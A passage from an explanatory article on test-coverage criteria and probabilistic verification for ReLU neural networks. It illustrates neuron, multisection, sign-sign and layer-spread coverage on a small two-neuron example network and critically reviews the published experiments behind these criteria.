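# Probabilistic verification and test coverage of neural networks

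## What coverage and verification mean for a program that was learned

Test coverage and probabilistic verification are two ways to measure how thoroughly someone has checked a neural network before relying on it. Coverage is the share of a chosen set, such as the network's internal units or the situations it may encounter, that the tests have exercised. Probabilistic verification bounds the probability that the network meets a stated requirement when its inputs follow a stated distribution.

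Coverage and verification methods for neural networks exist because nobody writes a network's rules. A programmer who builds a tax calculator puts each rule into the code, and a tester can try them all. A network's rules come out of a training procedure, which adjusts thousands or millions of numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. Developers influence those rules only indirectly, through the training data and the network's design, and mostly do not know what the rules are, as Pei, Cao and colleagues pointed out in *DeepXplore* (2017). The paper introduced an early system for testing networks by examining their internal workings.

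### How a ReLU network computes

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers, from the input through one or more hidden layers to the output, without loops. Each layer consists of neurons. A hidden neuron multiplies every number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. With u for the sum and v for the neuron's output, in the notation of Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, the calculation is

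u = b + w₁·v₁ + … + wₙ·vₙ, and v = ReLU(u) = max(0, u).

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs zero when u is negative and u otherwise. A neuron is "on" for a given input when u is positive and "off" otherwise. Training sets the weights and biases but doesn't change the form of the calculation.

Networks of this kind can be quite small. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) studied networks for aircraft collision avoidance and found that the best designs had three to five hidden layers of roughly 50 to 100 neurons each. It also found that ReLU matched or outperformed two other activation functions.

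An input's activation pattern records which neurons are on and which are off. Fixing the pattern determines whether each ReLU outputs zero or passes its sum through unchanged, so the whole network reduces to one linear formula, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) builds on this property and describes the network as a continuous piecewise linear function. The formula changes when an input crosses the boundary at which some neuron switches, but the output does not jump there.

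### The example network

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show all of this, and it will serve as the example throughout. The inputs x1 and x2 are independent, and each is uniform on [0,1], meaning that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The network computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y = h1 − h2

and the requirement is that y never exceeds 0.9. The weights are small whole numbers so that a reader can work out every quantity by hand. A trained network has the same form, with weights that the training procedure found.

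The neuron h1 switches at the line x1 + x2 = 1, and h2 switches at the line x1 = x2. These lines are the diagonals of the unit square and cut it into four triangles of equal area. Since the inputs are uniform, each triangle has probability 1/4.

| Neurons on | Part of the square | Formula for y | Probability | A sample input and its output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | left triangle | 0 | 1/4 | (0.2, 0.5) gives 0 |
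| h1 only | top triangle | x1 + x2 − 1 | 1/4 | (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.4 |
| h2 only | bottom triangle | x2 − x1 | 1/4 | (0.5, 0.2) gives −0.3 |
| both | right triangle | 2·x2 − 1 | 1/4 | (0.9, 0.4) gives −0.2 |

Subtracting x1 − x2 from x1 + x2 − 1 cancels x1 and gives the formula in the last row. For inputs in the right triangle, the output therefore does not depend on x1, although this is not obvious from the network's three lines.

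Two neurons allow 2² = 4 patterns, and here all four occur. Three hidden layers of 50 neurons, a size at the small end of the collision-avoidance designs, allow up to 2¹⁵⁰ patterns, about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵. Many of these correspond to no input, but there are still far too many to list in a table like the one above.

### Test suites, requirements and the missing right answer

A test suite is the set of inputs on which someone tests a network. A requirement is a statement about the output that should hold for every input or some class of inputs, and a failure is an input whose output violates the requirement. For the example network, checking a test takes one comparison with 0.9.

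*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, defines an inference error as a deviation of the output from the expected result, so identifying one requires knowing the expected result. In most real tasks, a person usually has to supply that result for each new input, such as a photograph or sensor reading, and the survey describes these labels as costly and laborious to obtain. Labelling can be difficult even for an expert. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program that classifies files as malicious or harmless. A security professional will have trouble classifying a file without executing it, and running every file in an isolated environment is slow.

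A deeper reason for the gap is that people use networks exactly where no logical specification of correct behaviour is available, as Mangal, Nori and Orso observe in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*. If anyone had been able to define the difference between a pedestrian and a lamp post in terms of pixels, they could have programmed it directly.

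One of the two main ways testers get around the problem is to check a partial requirement, which constrains the output without fully determining it. Examples are the limit of 0.9 and the requirement that a tiny change to an image should not alter its classification. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly to violate that second requirement.

The alternative is to run several networks built for the same task and look for disagreement. Pei and colleagues did this with driving networks, among others, and found one that correctly turned left in a road scene but turned right, into the guardrail, when the scene was slightly darker. When networks disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because networks trained on similar data can make the same mistake. The method also requires at least two different networks.

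### Coverage in ordinary software

Software engineers had a well-developed concept of test coverage long before neural networks became common. A coverage criterion defines a set of units and specifies when a test has exercised one of them. In ordinary software, the units are pieces of code. For example, statement coverage is the share of executable statements that at least one test has run.

A test can run every statement in a program without revealing a mistake in the code. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues illustrate this with two lines of code in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (NASA, 2001). The first line divides z by x if x > 1 and y = 0. The second adds 1 to z if z = 2 or y > 1. A single test with x = 2, y = 0 and z = 4 runs both the division and the addition and ends with z = 3. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the first line, the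 test would have run the same statements and still ended with z = 3.

Stricter criteria therefore examine the logic. A decision is a whole true-or-false expression, such as "A or B", and its conditions are the parts, A and B. Decision coverage requires tests that make each decision come out both true and false. For "A or B", one test with only A true and another with both false are enough, but each test would give the same result even if the programmer had left out B.

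Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes that gap by requiring the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For "A or B", this takes three tests: only A true, only B true, and both false. Comparing the first test with the third isolates the effect of A, and comparing the second with the third isolates the effect of B.

MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n inputs, whereas trying every combination needs 2ⁿ. In data that Hayhurst and colleagues report from five airborne systems, most logic expressions had a single condition, but two had between 36 and 76. For 36 inputs, testing all combinations would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests per second, while MC/DC can require as few as 37 tests.

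Regulators have built these measures into their approval processes. DO-178B, the aviation software standard that the tutorial explains, requires statement coverage for software levels A to C, decision coverage for A and B, and MC/DC only for level A, where a failure could be catastrophic. *DeepGauge* (2018) cites a spaceflight standard that requires 100% statement coverage for two critical levels.

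Under these rules, aviation engineers write tests from the requirements, not to run all the code. They then check which code the tests left untouched, because it may point to a missing requirement, a weak test or a function that nobody asked for. Code counts as "exercised" only if someone has also compared its behaviour with the requirement behind it. A coverage figure therefore depends on a list of requirements and a program whose structure reflects its behaviour.

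### Why covering a network's code reveals so little

A network weakens both supports. Its code can be written as follows, with the activation function in one place:

```
relu(u): if u > 0 then return u else return 0
h1 = relu(x1 + x2 - 1)
h2 = relu(x1 - x2)
y  = h1 - h2
```

With the single input (0.6, 0.8), the first call receives 0.4 and takes the "then" branch, and the second receives −0.2 and takes the "else" branch. Every statement has run, and the only decision has been both true and false. That decision contains a single condition, so MC/DC requires nothing more. This one test therefore achieves 100% statement, decision and MC/DC coverage, although its input lies in only one of the four triangles.

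Changing the 1 in the second line to 1.2 makes the network compute a different function, but the same test still achieves 100% code coverage. The network's behaviour depends on these numbers, which code coverage does not measure.

Larger networks behave the same way. Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks trained on five datasets, covering handwritten digits, photographs, driving scenes and two kinds of malware. For each network, ten randomly picked inputs ran every line of code, and for most networks a single input was enough. With the same ten inputs, neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test, ranged from 0.3% to 33.1%. Pei and colleagues took this as evidence that neuron coverage is the better measure of thoroughness. The experiment shows that code coverage cannot distinguish a thorough test suite from a careless one, but it does not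 show whether a measure that is harder to maximize is also better at exposing failures.

Recording branches in more detail does not help much. *TensorFuzz* (2018) points out that the software libraries underneath a network contain many branches, but that much of this branching depends on matrix sizes. The network's architecture fixes those sizes for every input, so quite different inputs often take the same path through the code.

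Certification engineers have reached the same conclusion. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) examined DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, and judged its structural coverage objectives achievable for a network but generally not representative. They also found no practical way to trace individual weights to requirements, so the aviation method's other basis, traceability, fails too. Their proposed route to certification avoids these problems by covering only low-criticality software at level D, where the standard does not apply the objectives in question.

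More recently, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, from two helicopter makers and an avionics company, also noted in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can yield 100% structural coverage. Code coverage is still useful for the ordinary software around a network, such as the operating system and hardware drivers, where the usual rules still apply.

### Three separate questions

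If testers cannot use code coverage to decide when to stop, they need another criterion. Three of the possible criteria are worth distinguishing because they apply to different questions.

Coverage measures how much a test suite has exercised, in whatever units the tester chooses. In the example network, testing one input in each triangle covers all four activation patterns but leaves every other point of the square untested. Coverage describes the test suite as much as the network, and a network with high coverage can still fail on inputs that the tests missed.

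Formal verification usually aims to determine whether a network can fail at all. Huang, Kroening and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that a method that gives a yes-or-no guarantee either affirms that the property holds or returns a counterexample. For the example network, one could find the largest value of each of the four formulas within its triangle and compare it with 0.9. Large networks have too many patterns for this approach, and Huang and colleagues note that the problem is computationally hard even for simple input-output requirements. Testing can handle much larger networks, but it doesn't provide this guarantee.

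How often a network fails depends on the input distribution as well as on the network and the requirement, because a faulty region matters more if inputs fall in it often. Mangal and colleagues argue that failure frequency is the appropriate thing to measure for networks. They reason that because training involves chance, a trained network is very unlikely to behave correctly on every input, and that it may be reasonable to accept one that fails only on very improbable inputs. On this view, a proof that covers every input is unnecessary, and a single counterexample is insufficient because it doesn't show how common such inputs are.

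Researchers disagree about what to measure. Some want to cover the neurons, and count a test as progress when it activates a neuron that no earlier test did. Others want to cover the learned rules, by testing each region of inputs in which the network shows one describable behaviour. A third group ignores the network's interior and tries to cover the situations it will meet, by dividing the possible inputs or operating conditions into cells and checking that tests have reached them. Still others prefer to measure the probability of failure under a stated input distribution.

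## The case for covering the network's neurons

Guo and colleagues divide coverage criteria for deep learning into those that measure a network's internal states, its input domain or its output behaviours. The earliest work in their survey dates from 2017 and measures internal states, an approach modelled on code coverage.

The argument for covering a network's neurons starts from ordinary programs, where a test cannot reveal an error in code that it does not run. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program with a faulty branch that runs only when the input equals the hexadecimal number 0xdeadbeef. A random 32-bit input has about one chance in 4.3 billion of triggering that branch. A tester who records which branches have run will see that this one has not, even without knowing what is wrong with it.

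A neuron that is off is like a branch that has not run. It outputs zero, so its outgoing weights don't affect the result, and a test that leaves it off cannot reveal a mistake in them. In the example network, the test (0.6, 0.8) leaves h2 off and gives y = 0.4. If training had produced y = h1 + h2 instead of y = h1 − h2, this test would still give 0.4.

Pei and colleagues imagine an image classifier that separates faces from cars and has one neuron that responds to noses and another to red. A photograph of a clown turns both on strongly, and the network may call it a car. Random test photographs rarely include clowns, so they are unlikely to reveal the error. Pei and colleagues add that one cannot always match a neuron to a recognisable feature. Another difficulty is that the error comes from two neurons acting together, while their proposed criterion checks each neuron separately. A test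 set with an ordinary face and a red car would turn on both neurons but leave the combination untested.

### Counting neurons and dividing their ranges

The criterion in question is neuron coverage. With t for the threshold, T for the test suite, N for the set of neurons and out(n, x) for the output of neuron n on input x,

NC(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

where the vertical bars mean "the number of". (The formula that Pei and colleagues print has "for all x", but their definition in words requires only one test.)

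With t = 0, the single test (0.9, 0.4) gives h1 = 0.3 and h2 = 0.5, so neuron coverage is 100%. However, the test covers only one of the four activation patterns. A tester who stopped here would leave the other three triangles untested, and they contain three quarters of all inputs.

*DeepGauge* refines the measure by considering how strongly each neuron responds. The tester runs the training data through the network and records every neuron's lowest and highest output. *DeepGauge* calls the interval between them the neuron's major function region and everything outside it the corner-case region, and argues that errors can occur in either.

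To measure the major function region, k-multisection neuron coverage divides the interval into k equal sections and counts those that the tests reach:

KMNC(T, k) = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

Two further criteria measure the corner cases. Neuron boundary coverage counts both ends of the range, and strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper end:

NBC(T) = (neurons that exceed high + neurons that fall below low) / (2 × |N|)

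SNAC(T) = (neurons that exceed high) / |N|

In each case one test is enough to count.

If the training data fill the unit square, both neurons of the example network have a range from 0 to 1. The test (0.9, 0.4) reaches one section of each neuron, so it scores 10% when k = 10 (2 of 20 sections) and 50% when k = 2 (2 of 4). No input in the square takes a neuron out of its range, so both boundary criteria stay at zero. Even with less complete training data, a ReLU neuron never outputs less than zero, so no test can reach the lower corner case of a neuron that was off for at least one training input. If every neuron was off for at least one training input, boundary coverage cannot exceed 50%.

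### When the units line up with the failures

Whether the coverage criteria help to find failures depends on where the failures are. The example network violates its requirement when y exceeds 0.9, which happens only near the corner (1, 1). In the top triangle the condition is x1 + x2 > 1.9, and in the right triangle it is x2 > 0.95. The two failure regions have areas of 0.0025 and 0.00125, so failures occupy 0.00375 of the square. All of them have h1 above 0.9, and the criteria differ in how close to 0.9 they require tests to bring h1.

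| Unit that a test must reach | Area of the unit | Chance that a random input from it fails |
|---|---|---|
| h1 above 0 (neuron coverage) | 0.5 | 0.75% |
| h1 above 0.5 (the upper of two sections) | 0.125 | 3% |
| h1 above 0.9 (the top one of ten) | 0.005 | 75% |
| h1 above 0.95 (the top one of twenty) | 0.00125 | 100% |

If each neuron's range is divided into twenty sections, a test suite cannot reach full coverage without exposing a failure, but if it is divided into two, a suite with full coverage will probably miss the failures. A criterion helps when at least one of its units consists largely of failing inputs. The definition of k-multisection coverage gives the tester no way to know that twenty is the right number for this network, and the sections of h2 do not help because every failure has h2 below 0.05. A proponent can fairly reply that the tester does not know in advance which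 neuron's sections will help. If the requirement had been that y never falls below −0.9, the top section of h2 would have been the useful one, so covering every neuron prepares the tester for both requirements.

But full coverage with ten sections does not guarantee that the tests find a failure. Ten tests with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.04, 0.14 and so on up to 0.94 reach every section of both neurons and score 100%. All ten lie in the right triangle, and the network passes them all because its largest output is 0.88.

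The training data matter as well. If no training input had pushed h1 above 0.8, the top section would end at 0.8, and no choice of k would require a test near the failures. Strong neuron activation coverage would require a test with h1 above 0.8, in a region of area 0.02 where about 19% of inputs fail. The corner-case criteria are meant for this situation, where the network fails in a range that its training never reached.

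### Relations between neurons

The remaining criteria in *DeepGauge* compare the neurons of one layer with each other. Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer on at least one test:

TKNC(T, k) = (neurons that rank in the top k of their layer on at least one test) / |N|

The thinking is that the most active neurons characterise what a layer mainly does. On the test (0.9, 0.4), h2 is the more active of the two hidden neurons, so top-1 coverage is 50%. Adding (0.6, 0.8), where h1 is the more active, raises coverage to 100%. A related measure, top-k neuron patterns, is the number of different combinations of top neurons across all layers that the tests have produced.

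Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC, the aviation criterion that requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision by itself. In their version, a neuron is a decision and the neurons in the layer before it are its conditions. A unit is a pair made up of one condition and one decision, and it takes two tests to cover it. (The definition also allows groups of neurons in place of single ones.) For sign-sign coverage, the two tests must satisfy three requirements:

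- the condition neuron is on in one test and off in the other
- every other neuron in its layer keeps its state
- the decision neuron is on in one test and off in the other.

The example network has only one hidden layer, so the sign of y can serve as the decision. The tests (0.5, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.8) cover the pair (h1, y). In the first test, h1 is off, h2 is on and y = −0.3. In the second, both are on and y = 0.6, so h1 has switched, h2 has not, and y has changed sign. The tests (0.6, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.4) cover the pair (h2, y) in the same way, because h1 stays on, h2 switches from off to on, and y goes from 0.4 to −0.2. These four tests give 100% sign-sign coverage, but none of them comes close to breaking the requirement.

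An output can also change greatly without any neuron switching, so Sun and colleagues added three variants in which a large change of value replaces a change of sign. The developer decides what counts as large. In the table below, a change is large if the value at least doubles in size.

| Variant | What happens to h1 | What happens to y | Two tests that cover (h1, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign-sign | switches; h2 does not | changes sign | (0.5, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.8): y goes from −0.3 to 0.6 |
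| value-sign | changes value; no neuron switches | changes sign | (0.9, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.8): y goes from −0.2 to 0.6 |
| sign-value | switches; h2 does not | changes value, keeps its sign | (0.5, 0.2) and (0.95, 0.1): y goes from −0.3 to −0.8 |
| value-value | changes value; no neuron switches | changes value, keeps its sign | (0.5, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.95): y goes from 0.1 to 0.85 |

For this network, the value-value variant comes closest to detecting the problem. Moving from (0.6, 0.8) to the failing input (0.95, 0.98) switches no neuron and leaves y positive, so only a criterion that records values can detect the difference. The result depends heavily on how a large change is defined. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required the decision neuron's value to grow at least twofold for sign-value coverage and fivefold for value-value coverage, and they admit that these choices were experimental.

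Sun and colleagues prove that sign-sign coverage is stricter than neuron coverage. A neuron that switches between two tests must be on in one of them, so a test suite that covers every pair of neurons also turns on every neuron. But the single test (0.9, 0.4) has full neuron coverage and no sign-sign coverage, because there is no second test to compare it with.

They present their criteria as a compromise between weak criteria, which are too easily satisfied, and covering every activation pattern, which is computationally infeasible. They note that a few inputs from the training data can reach 100% neuron coverage. A network with three hidden layers of 50 neurons has 150 neurons to turn on and 5,000 pairs of neurons in adjacent hidden layers, but up to 2¹⁵⁰ activation patterns.

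### Scoring the spread of a whole layer

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, object to treating neurons as separate units, because the neurons of a layer work jointly and a neuron below the threshold still affects the result. With a threshold of 0.4, the test (0.9, 0.4) leaves h1 uncovered, although h1 contributes 0.3 to the output. They were also responding to earlier research that found little correlation between neuron criteria and the quality of a test suite.

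Some criteria already compared whole records of neuron outputs. Surprise coverage measures how far a test's record is from the records for the training data. It divides the range of possible distances into buckets and counts the buckets the tests reach. Cluster coverage counts groups of records that lie further apart than a set distance. Both require the tester to choose cut-offs, and Yuan and colleagues found the results were usually very sensitive to those choices.

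Their own criterion, neural coverage or NLC, has no cut-offs. It measures how widely the outputs of a layer spread over the test suite. The spread of one neuron is its variance, the average squared distance of its output from its mean. For two neurons, the covariance is positive if their outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. For a layer of m neurons, NLC adds up the absolute values of all the entries in the layer's covariance matrix and divides by m²:

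NLC = sum over layers of (1/m²) × (sum of |cov(i, j)| for i and j from 1 to m)

where cov(i, i) is the variance of neuron i.

In the example network's hidden layer, the single test (0.9, 0.4) has no spread and scores 0. The two tests (1, 1) and (1, 0) give the outputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) for h1 and h2. Each variance is 0.25 and the covariance is −0.25, so the score is 4 × 0.25 / 4 = 0.25. A large random sample from the square has variances of 1/18 and a covariance of −1/144, so its score is 1/32, or about 0.03. The two well-separated tests score eight times as high as thousands of random ones, and one of the two, (1, 1), happens to be a failure.

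A new test can lower a variance if it lies close to the mean. A coverage score that falls when someone adds a test would be awkward to use, so Yuan and colleagues update the value only when it rises.

NLC is a score with no fixed maximum, rather than a proportion. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison of test suites for image classifiers, the suites raised the training data's score by between 0 and 20,327.5. A tester can use NLC to rank two test suites for one network, but not to judge how much testing remains.

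### What the original experiments measured

Pei and colleagues built a search method that changes inputs to activate new neurons and make similar networks disagree. Its tests had on average 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of randomly picked inputs, and 33.2% higher than the same number of adversarial examples. The tests exposed thousands of wrong behaviours in fifteen networks. But because the search also aimed directly at disagreement, the number of errors is not evidence that coverage found them. Pei and colleagues write that high neuron coverage alone may not produce many errors. They included it for variety, because a search for disagreement alone might keep finding the same underlying fault in different forms.

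*DeepGauge* measured how coverage changed when known failures were added to a test suite. The experiments used three small LeNet classifiers trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and two large networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each network, the researchers combined the original test images with an equal number of adversarial examples. On LeNet-4, adding examples from one attack that alters a small number of pixels raised coverage with 10,000 sections from 39.7% to 52.3%, boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2% and strong activation coverage from 13.5% to 27.7%. The paper concludes that higher coverage may indicate a higher chance of detecting defects.

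A weakness of the comparison is that each combined suite is twice as large as the original, and adding tests can never lower these scores. A second batch of ordinary images would on average cover as many units as the first, with some overlap, so the larger size alone could as much as double a score. Most of the gains on LeNet-4 fall within that limit. For top-k patterns on ImageNet, the score was little more than a count of the images. The 5,000 original images produced 4,999 patterns, and the combined suites of 10,000 images for ResNet-50, the larger network, produced between 9,948 and 9,998.

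Some of the increases are too large for this explanation. On ResNet-50, an attack that adds noise in many small steps raised boundary coverage from 4.1% to 11.5% and strong activation coverage from 4.7% to 13.1%. Adversarial examples evidently do push neurons outside the range of values they took during training. But the experiment doesn't show that an input that pushes a neuron out of its range is likely to cause a failure, because it included no images with similar noise that the network still classified correctly.

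Sun and colleagues generated tests to satisfy coverage criteria, then measured how many exposed failures. They trained ten digit classifiers with three to five hidden layers each, and used an optimisation program to construct pairs of inputs that cover each pair of neurons. Sign-sign coverage reached between 86.7% and 100%. Between 5.8% and 18.9% of the sign-sign test pairs contained an adversarial example, compared with 4.5% to 21.1% for value-value coverage. These are substantial yields for networks that were at least 97% accurate. But the program also kept the two inputs of each pair as close together as it could, to find good adversarial examples, so the yields cannot be attributed to the coverage criterion alone.

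### Why the percentages are not comparable

A figure of 90% neuron coverage does not mean the same thing from one network to the next, though developers will probably assume it does, because 90% statement coverage means roughly the same thing from one program to the next. One reason for the difference is that nothing fixes the scale of a hidden layer. Multiplying the incoming weights and biases of h1 and h2 by 10 and dividing their outgoing weights by 10 leaves the example network's y unchanged for every input. But with a threshold of 0.6, the change raises the neuron coverage of the test (0.9, 0.4) from 0% to 100%, because the neurons' outputs rise from 0.3 and 0.5 to 3 and 5. NLC rises a hundredfold. Similarly, one threshold can be strict in one layer and lenient in the next. Sign-sign and k-multisection coverage avoid this problem, because signs do not change and the recorded ranges grow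 with the outputs.

In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured coverage in ten networks of 5 to 54 layers at several thresholds. They tested the LeNet networks on MNIST and the VGG and ResNet networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. The table gives neuron coverage for the shallowest and deepest network of each family.

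| Network | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | 54.76% | 26.19% | 23.81% |
| LeNet, 7 layers | 82.56% | 70.54% | 64.34% |
| VGG, 11 layers | 87.58% | 70.98% | 21.28% |
| VGG, 19 layers | 88.33% | 66.12% | 17.09% |
| ResNet, 21 layers | 99.94% | 90.15% | 43.14% |
| ResNet, 54 layers | 99.95% | 83.78% | 20.36% |

At a threshold of 0.3, the 54-layer network looks almost completely tested and the 7-layer network does not, but at 0.9 the order is reversed. The two networks also differ in design and test images, so depth alone does not explain the difference. Comparing networks within a family reduces this problem, but the families follow no common pattern. Coverage rises with depth among the LeNet networks at every threshold, and falls with depth among the ResNet networks from 0.6 upwards. Li and colleagues say that coverage decreases as depth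 increases, which is not true of their LeNet networks. The lack of a common pattern may be partly because the score is an average over all neurons, so adding a layer changes the mix of neurons being averaged.

The number of sections has a comparable effect. For the 54-layer network, k-multisection coverage falls from 99.45% with ten sections to 57.65% with 10,000. The test set has 10,000 images, and each image reaches at most one section of a given neuron, so full coverage with 10,000 sections would require that, for every neuron, no two images land in the same section.

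Sign-sign coverage has no parameters to set, but it still depends on the size of the test suite. On the 7-layer network, Li and colleagues found that it rose from 1.86% with 100 images to 11.94% with 6,400. Ordinary images seldom isolate one neuron, so Sun and colleagues had to construct their pairs.

Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, measured the coverage of ResNet20 by its standard test set, using neuron coverage, four of *DeepGauge*'s criteria and the four MC/DC variants. Neuron coverage was 99.16% at a threshold of 0.5 and 13.99% at 0.75. Boundary coverage was 5.55%, sign-sign coverage 24.66% and value-value coverage 99.63%. The same test set could therefore look nearly complete or nearly worthless if a report gave only one of these figures.

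Papers that use the same name for a coverage criterion do not always calculate it the same way. Under *DeepGauge*'s formula, top-k coverage cannot fall as k rises, because the five most active neurons are always among the ten most active. Yet Li and colleagues report that it fell from 96.19% at k = 5 to 28.57% at k = 35 for the 5-layer LeNet, and Usman and colleagues report that it fell from 88.57% at k = 10 to 1% at k = 1,000 for the smallest of their LeNet networks. Their software must be computing something other than *DeepGauge*'s formula.

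Usman and colleagues suggest that developers could use coverage to choose between models trained for the same task, by favouring the one that scores high on most criteria. The risk is that the ranking can change with the threshold. The two ResNet networks in the table above had the same task and test set, but the deeper one has marginally higher coverage at a threshold of 0.3 and almost 23 percentage points lower coverage at 0.9.

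## The case for covering the rules a network has learned

In the aviation method, code counts as exercised only after someone has compared its behaviour with a requirement. Knowing that a single neuron was on gives a tester little to compare, because it does not show what the network did. A learned rule is a region of inputs together with the one describable behaviour the network shows there. A tester can judge whether that behaviour is acceptable, and a rule without a test is a specific gap in the test suite.

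Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *NPC* that each new path through an ordinary program exercises new logic, but nobody knows whether turning on one more neuron in a network produces a new kind of decision.

### What can count as a rule

Researchers have tried several kinds of rule, and each has a counterpart in the example network.

| Kind of rule | In the example network |
|---|---|
| activation pattern with its formula | if both neurons are on, y = 2·x2 − 1 |
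| path of decisive neurons | whenever y is positive, the positive contribution comes from h1 |
| hidden feature | the sum inside h1, x1 + x2 − 1, is above 0 |
| causal link between neurons | an increase in h2 lowers y |
| if-then rule about the inputs | if x2 < 0.5, then y ≤ 0 |

A rule can be based on just part of the activation pattern. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) works with decision patterns, which fix some neurons as on or off and leave the others free. The aim is to find a pattern that guarantees a stated property of the output for every input that fits it. The pattern is minimal if freeing any one of its fixed neurons would break the guarantee. In the example network, "h1 off" is a minimal pattern for the requirement that y never exceeds 0.9, because y then equals −h2, which is never positive. This rule covers the left and bottom triangles, so half of the square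 needs no tests. According to the paper, a formal proof of such a guarantee may not be feasible for large networks.

Sun and colleagues identify causal links by observation, using the paired tests of sign-sign coverage. A tester can also intervene directly. Setting h2 to zero on the input (0.9, 0.4) raises y from −0.2 to 0.3, but on (0.6, 0.8) it changes nothing because h2 is already zero. Ji, Ma and colleagues have proposed a causality-aware coverage criterion, cited in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), a critical review of the paper that introduced NLC.

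### Support, precision and fidelity

The support of a rule is the probability that an input falls under it. Its precision is the share of those inputs on which the network behaves as the rule states. Fidelity is a property of a whole set of rules, and measures how often the set predicts the network's behaviour correctly. For a rule with region R and behaviour B, and an input x drawn from the input distribution,

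support = P(x lies in R)

precision = P(the network shows B on x, given that x lies in R)

fidelity = P(the rule set's prediction for x matches the network's behaviour)

Two if-then rules give a rough description of the sign of y in the example network.

| Rule | Support | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| if x2 < 0.5, then y ≤ 0 | 50% | 100% |
| if x2 ≥ 0.5, then y > 0 | 50% | 75% |

The second rule is wrong in the upper half of the left triangle, where y is 0. That area is one eighth of the square, so the fidelity of the pair is 87.5%.

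These measures compare the rules with the network, not with the requirement. The rule "if x1 + x2 > 1.9 and x2 ≥ x1, then y > 0.9" has 100% precision, but every input that falls under it is a failure.

Coverage also depends on the test suite. The simplest measure is the share of rules that at least one test has exercised. A weighted version adds up the support of those rules, which gives the probability that an input the network receives in use will fall under a tested rule.

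The two versions agree for the four activation patterns, which each have a support of 1/4, but they can differ widely. Suppose the tester splits the top and right triangles where h1 reaches 0.9, to give outputs near the limit their own rules. This makes six rules, and the two new ones have a combined support of 0.005. A test suite that covers only the other four has a coverage of 67% by number and 99.5% by support, yet all the failures lie in the two rules it misses. Weighting by support is reasonable for describing ordinary use, but a gap like this barely lowers the weighted coverage.

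### One test for every rule

A tester who runs one random test in each of the four triangles can report that the tests cover 100% of the activation patterns. Failures make up 1% of the top triangle (0.0025 of 0.25) and 0.5% of the right triangle (0.00125 of 0.25). The other two triangles contain none. The probability that all four tests miss the failures is therefore

0.99 × 0.995 = 0.98505, or about 98.5%.

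Running more tests per rule raises the chance of finding a failure only slowly. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, a tester needs 199 random tests in each triangle, or 796 in total. A tester who knew nothing about the rules and drew random inputs from the whole square would need 798.

The rules are more useful when the tester also knows what the network does in each of them. Since "h1 off" guarantees the requirement, the tester can skip two triangles and reach the same 95% with 398 tests. The linear formulas help even more, because a linear formula takes its largest value over a triangle at one of the corners. The four triangles have only five distinct corners, which are the corners of the square and its centre. Testing these five points shows whether every input meets the requirement, and the test at (1, 1), where y = 1, reveals the failure. This method scales poorly, however,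 because a box with 20 inputs has more than a million corners even before any neuron divides it.

### Why rules have to be merged

With two inputs, each neuron in a single hidden layer switches along a straight line. A third line can cross the first two at no more than two points. These points split it into three pieces, and each piece cuts one existing region in two. Three neurons therefore give at most 4 + 3 = 7 patterns, although there are 2³ = 8 combinations of on and off. In general, n neurons in one layer with d inputs give at most

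C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

patterns, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of n. For 50 neurons and 5 inputs, the sum is

1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936.

This is a tiny fraction of the 2⁵⁰ conceivable combinations, but still too many to test one by one. If a person needed ten seconds to label each test, labelling one test per pattern would take almost 6,600 hours. Further layers can divide the regions again.

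Testers therefore have to merge patterns into broader rules, and their tests of a merged rule can miss a faulty pattern within it. Suppose someone merges all 2,369,936 patterns into 1,000 rules of equal size and exactly one pattern is faulty. If every pattern has the same support, one random test in each merged rule hits the faulty pattern with a probability of about 1 in 2,370, but coverage is 100% whether or not a test hits it. Merging is harmless when the patterns in a group behave alike, so the effectiveness of a method for covering rules depends on how it groups inputs.

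### Paths of decisive neurons

Xie and colleagues group inputs by the neurons that contributed most to the network's decision. Their criterion, neuron path coverage, applies to classifiers, which compute a score for each class and output the class with the highest score.

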